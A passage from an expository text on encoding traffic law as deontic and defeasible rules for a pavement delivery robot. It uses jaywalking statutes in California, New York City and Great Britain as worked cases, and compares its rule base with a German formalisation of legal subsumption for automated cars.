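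Olson and colleagues built 1,536 such dialogues to cover every combination of conflict and tested an assistant called SocialBot on them. It gave the expected answer every time. Because the researchers also wrote the expected answers, the perfect score is good evidence that the program follows the rules, but not that the rules capture what people mean.

The rules also depend on the assistant knowing which acts fall under which others. Suppose Karli first lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions and later forbids it to share her medical records. If it doesn't know that prescriptions are part of her medical records, it won't recognise that the prohibition covers them and will keep telling her husband about them.

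## Jaywalking as a worked case

A pedestrian who jaywalks makes the same movements as one who crosses the road lawfully. Whether stepping off a kerb is an offence depends on where the kerb is, what the signal shows and which city or country the road is in. The word "jaywalking" doesn't help an agent much either, because the Californian laws that people call jaywalking laws don't use it. They forbid several narrower acts, such as crossing in the middle of certain blocks or starting to cross while the signal shows a raised hand.

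Suppose a delivery robot travels along pavements, and at each kerb it can either step off or wait. Suppose also that the law treats it as a pedestrian. This second assumption is itself a counts-as norm, and the designer would have to check it in each jurisdiction, because the legislators were writing about people.

### California: limits on enforcement

Section 21955 of the California Vehicle Code applies between two adjacent intersections controlled by signals or police officers, where "pedestrians shall not cross the roadway at any place except in a crosswalk". Since January 2023, the section has also barred officers from stopping a pedestrian for breaking this rule unless a reasonably careful person would realise there is an immediate danger of a collision. The legislature added the same limit to more than ten other sections on pedestrians, and the limit also covers related local ordinances.

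People have described this change in opposite ways. The office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, announced in *Ting Bill Reforming California's Jaywalking Laws Signed By The Governor* (2022) that the bill "legalizes safe street crossings". The San Diego Police Department told its officers that it does not legalise jaywalking, in a training bulletin titled *"Freedom to Walk Act" Updates to Vehicle Code* (2022).

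The wording supports the police, because the new part limits stops for violations that put nobody in immediate danger, which presupposes that a safe crossing can still be a violation. The bill's history supports them too. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, *AB 2147* (2022), compares it with an earlier bill by Ting that would have removed nearly all the restrictions and forbidden pedestrians to enter the road only when doing so creates an immediate hazard. The governor vetoed that bill in 2021 because he feared it would lead to more deaths, and the second bill kept the restrictions but limited the stops.

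Ting's main concern was unequal policing. The committee cited data from four police forces for 2018 to 2020, in which Black residents were 3 to 4.3 times more likely than white residents to be stopped for jaywalking. This disparity is a good reason to restrict the police, but it does not make mid-block crossing lawful for a robot.

The pedestrian robot's rules should therefore stay as they were. The new norm belongs in the rules of an agent that works for the police:

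```
violates_21955, no_danger ⇒O ¬stop_pedestrian
```

If the designer instead permitted the pedestrian robot to cross mid-block whenever the road is clear, the robot would report these crossings as lawful and mislead anyone who relied on its reports. A learning robot could make a similar mistake without any such permission. If the designer penalised it only when it received a ticket, it would learn that crossing an empty road mid-block carries no penalty. The penalty should apply to every prohibited crossing, whether or not an officer could enforce the prohibition.

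A robot that obeys section 21955 will be stricter than most Californians. Supporters of the bill told the committee that most people cross mid-block when it is safe and convenient. A designer might reasonably want the robot to do the same, such as when a long detour would delay a delivery of medicine. In that case, the designer should give the norm a low weight and let the robot record a violation, because writing an exception into the norm would hide the decision to break it.

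### New York City: a prohibition removed

New York City used to prohibit pedestrians from starting to cross against a steady raised hand. *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (New York City Council, 2024) removed that prohibition. Pedestrians may now cross against the hand, and they may cross at any point on any roadway except a limited-access highway. In both cases they must yield to traffic that has the right of way, but failing to yield is not a violation.

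A designer should respond by deleting the prohibitions on crossing against the signal and crossing mid-block. Adding an explicit permission would also have helped for a few months in 2025. The local law took effect in late February, but the city's traffic rules are a separate text, and the New York City Department of Transportation lists June 26, 2025 as the effective date of its amendment to them, *Jaywalking*. Between those dates, a robot that had loaded both texts would have found the old prohibition still in the traffic rules. With the new permission written as a defeater, the robot could have worked out that it was free to cross.

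The permission does not cover limited-access highways. A lawyer might infer from this that pedestrians may not cross them, but the robot cannot, because the absence of a permission does not prove a prohibition. So the designer has to add the prohibition separately.

#### An obligation that one can break without a violation

In the clause on yielding, the council has imposed an obligation but added that breaking it is not a violation. This does not fit Neufeld's definition, under which any action that leaves an obligation unfulfilled is a violation.

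The duty to yield is better treated as an obligation than as advice, because the same law preserves the duty of care towards other people on the road. A spokesperson for the mayor also said that people may still be liable in civil actions for accidents they cause by jaywalking, as The Independent reported in *'I'm walking here!'*. The obligation should go in a separate set of norms about care and liability, so that a robot that fails to yield breaks a norm in that set without violating the traffic code.

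Some of the amended traffic rules are advice. In its *Notice of Adoption* (2025), the New York City Department of Transportation replaced "shall" with "are advised" or "are cautioned" in several rules for pedestrians. Pedestrians are now advised to follow signals and the lawful directions of officers, although other laws may still oblige them to obey an officer. They are permitted to cross outside a crosswalk at an intersection but are cautioned against it. The permission and the caution are consistent as long as the designer does not translate "cautioned against" as "forbidden".

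A designer may still want the robot to follow the advice. Neufeld deliberately makes no distinction between legal, ethical and social norms, so the supervisor could treat the advice like any other norm. Its reports would then need to label each norm's source. Otherwise, an inspector who read that the robot had committed a violation by crossing against the hand might think it had broken the law.

### Great Britain: mostly advice

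Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking. The Highway Code, the official guide to road rules, uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice, and waiting for the green figure is advice. Pedestrians do have a few legal duties. For example, they must keep off motorways, and section 37 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to cross when a uniformed constable regulating traffic has directed them to stop.

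A robot that kept its Californian rules in London would wait at many kerbs where the law allowed it to cross. If it had no norm about constables, it could also break the law by crossing on a green figure while a constable was holding pedestrians back.

### A rule base for California

The following rules cover the robot's choice at a Californian kerb. They are written for the violation check, in which the robot adds step_off to the facts and looks for a broken prohibition.

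```
r1:    step_off, stop_hand →C against_signal
r2:    step_off, no_crosswalk, between_signals →C cross_midblock
r3:    step_off, countdown, too_slow →C finish_late
r4:    step_off, no_crosswalk, city_ban →C break_city_ban
r5:    step_off, vehicle_close →C fail_to_yield
r6:    ⇒C ¬against_signal
r7:    ⇒O ¬against_signal
r8:    officer_waves, step_off ⇝O against_signal
```

Rule r6 is the default for crossing against the signal, and r7 is the prohibition. The other four acts each need a similar pair, which brings the total to sixteen rules. The robot's cameras supply facts such as stop_hand, and its map supplies between_signals and city_ban. A small program outputs too_slow if the robot needs more time to cross than remains on the countdown.

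Rule r2 comes from section 21955, and r5 comes from other sections that forbid pedestrians to enter the path of a vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. Rules r1 and r3 come from section 21456, on pedestrian signals. Rule r4 is included because state law lets local authorities ban crossing outside crosswalks. One Californian city does this in Chapter 12.07 of its code, which requires pedestrians to cross streets at marked or unmarked crosswalks.

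In every row of the table, no vehicle is close. The fourth column gives the difficulty that decides the result.

| Situation | Stepping off the kerb | Rules that decide it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a crosswalk with the walk signal | Allowed | No prohibition broken | Context: the signal |
| At a crosswalk against a steady hand | Forbidden | r1, r7 | Context: the signal |
| Mid-block, with signals at both ends of the block | Forbidden | r2 and its prohibition | Context: the location |
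| Mid-block, with a signal at only one end | Allowed | No prohibition broken | Context: the location |
| The same, in a city that requires crosswalks | Forbidden | r4 and its prohibition | Context: local law |
| At a crosswalk against a steady hand, with an officer waving the robot across | Allowed | r8 lifts r7 | Exception |
| Mid-block between signals, with an officer waving the robot across | Forbidden, on the wording of the statute | r2 and its prohibition | Exception |
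| At a crosswalk, with five seconds of countdown left and eight seconds of road to cross | Forbidden | r3 and its prohibition | Act made up of several parts |

#### Knowing which block it is

The rows about mid-block crossing require a map that includes junctions as well as signals. Suppose a side street without signals joins the road between two intersections that have them. On a plain reading, the two controlled intersections are not adjacent, so section 21955 does not apply on either side of the side street. A robot that only looked for a signal in each direction would wrongly treat the whole stretch as forbidden.

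The answer can also change during the day. If a signal fails, the intersection no longer has a working signal, so the prohibition plausibly lapses until an officer arrives to direct traffic. The robot has to update between_signals after each change.

If a car is approaching, the result depends on vehicle_close, and the robot may not be able to tell how fast the car is going. The statute forbids stepping out only if the hazard is immediate, so the designer has to choose a distance or a level of risk at which vehicle_close becomes true. It would be a mistake to use the test for when Californian police may stop someone. The Senate committee warned that by the time an officer can establish immediate danger, it may be too late to prevent an injury. The same would be true of a robot that waited for that much danger before it stayed on the kerb.

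#### Five seconds of signal and eight seconds of road

Under section 21456, a pedestrian may start to cross during a countdown but must finish before the hand turns steady. When the robot steps off with five seconds left, it has not yet violated the section.

Rule r3 brings the later violation forward to the moment of choice:

1. The robot needs eight seconds and has five, so too_slow is a fact.
2. It adds step_off to the facts.
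3. By r3, it follows that the robot finishes late.
4. Finishing late is forbidden, so the check reports a violation and the robot waits.

Without r3, the check would let the robot step off the curb. Five seconds later, the robot would still need three more seconds to finish crossing, and it could not undo its late start.

The result depends on the robot's speed. If it can move 60% faster, it can cross in five seconds, so the designer should list "step off at full speed" as a separate action and compute too_slow for each speed. The result also depends on whether the robot may turn back. Read literally, the duty is to complete the crossing, so returning to the kerb does not satisfy it. A more lenient reading would require only that the robot be off the road in time. Stepping off and turning back would then be lawful, but the robot would not complete its delivery that way.

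The statute has a gap for a robot that starts crossing during the countdown and miscalculates. The clause requiring pedestrians to carry on to a pavement or safety zone once the hand is steady applies only to those who started on the walk signal. The late robot breaks the duty to finish in time whether it walks on or stands still. Another section forbids pedestrians to stop or delay traffic unnecessarily in a crosswalk. If the designer adds this norm, standing still breaks two norms and walking on breaks one, so the robot should keep walking under Neufeld's lesser-evil count.

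The countdown also shows why the source of a rule matters. Until 2018, it was illegal in California to start crossing during a countdown, as KQED explained in *New Law Will Allow Crossing Street While Signal Counts Down*. It is still illegal to start on a flashing hand without a countdown, so the fact stop_hand must cover that case. A safety card from the California Office of Traffic Safety, however, tells pedestrians not to leave the kerb during a countdown. A designer who worked from the card would keep the robot on the kerb even with twenty seconds left and a narrow road to cross.

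#### What an officer's wave permits

Section 21462 requires pedestrians to obey traffic signals "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer". It also has a similar exception for emergencies, which the rule base leaves out. Rule r8 states the officer exception as a permission at the same level as the prohibition, with the robot's action as a condition. If an officer waves the robot across in front of a vehicle that is too close, r5 still applies and the robot waits.

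Two other sections repeat the duty to obey signals but omit the exception for an officer's directions. One, section 21456.1, applies where pedestrian signals and traffic lights operate together, as they do at most large junctions. If the designer turned each section into a separate prohibition, an officer's wave would lift only one of the prohibitions and the robot would stay on the kerb. The rule base therefore treats all the sections as one duty with one exception. This is a safe interpretation, since it would make no sense to punish pedestrians for following an officer's directions.

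The case where the officer waves the robot across mid-block is harder. Section 21955 contains no exception for officers, and the exception in section 21462 concerns signals, so the rule base forbids the crossing. Most people would follow the officer, and a designer could add a defeater for cross_midblock after asking a lawyer. The designer should avoid creating a single "jaywalking" category with a single permission, because the officer's wave would then excuse all five acts, including stepping in front of a car.

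### Subsumption: how lawyers bring facts under a rule

Lawyers decide whether a statute applies to a case by defining the statute's terms and checking whether the facts fit the definitions, a procedure they call subsumption. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) turns this procedure into rules for an automated car, using the four steps that German law students learn for writing legal opinions. Its example is section 26 of the German road traffic regulations, on the driver's duty at zebra crossings. The table compares this example with the robot's choice in California.

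| Step | Car at a German zebra crossing | Robot at a Californian kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What must the driver do here under section 26? | Would stepping off here break section 21955? |
| Definition | A zebra marking and a blue sign indicate a pedestrian crossing | The section covers crossing outside a crosswalk between adjacent controlled intersections |
| Subsumption | This junction has the marking and the sign | Both neighbouring intersections have signals, and there is no crosswalk here |
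| Result | The driver must let the pedestrian cross, and wait if necessary | It would, so the robot should wait |

The definition plays the same role as a counts-as norm, and the subsumption applies it to the facts. The main difference from the violation check is in the question step, where a lawyer uses experience to choose a statute that might apply. The violation check tests the action against every prohibition in the rule base, so the robot doesn't have to choose the relevant one, but it can't find a prohibition that is missing from the rule base.

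Salem and colleagues wrote the German example as four rules:

1. If the marking and the sign are present, there is a pedestrian crossing.
2. If a person is in the area next to the crossing, that person visibly wants to use it.
3. If the crossing is in the car's path and a person visibly wants to use it, the car must make this possible.
4. If the first three rules apply, the car stops in the zone before the crossing.

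The statute protects people who visibly want to cross, but neither it nor the official guidance defines this, so the researchers wrote their own definition as the second rule. When they ran the rules on a model of the scene, the program correctly derived that the car should stop. They noticed, however, that the car would stop for anyone standing near the crossing, including someone waiting for a friend. They suggest that court judgments, observations of traffic or programs that predict what pedestrians will do could supply a better definition. Anyone who disagrees with the current one can find it in the second rule and change it, which would be much harder if it were part of a trained network.

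The formal version also drops the legal opinion's conclusion that the driver is obliged to wait. Its fourth rule derives only that the car stops in a certain zone. The rules have no operator for obligation, so they cannot represent a car that ought to stop but doesn't. The rule language also has no defeasible rules, so a later rule cannot withdraw the conclusion if a police officer waves the car on. Deontic rules like r7 and r8 could express both the obligation and the exception.

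Salem and colleagues then tried a second scene, in which a parked vehicle hides the area where pedestrians approach the crossing. Their rules contained no concept of a hidden area, so the program could not infer that the car should slow. Their software can detect contradictions between rules but not a missing concept, and they conclude that experts still have to check every scene. The Californian rule base has the same gap. If a parked van hides an approaching car, the robot cannot prove vehicle_close, and the default allows it to step off the curb.
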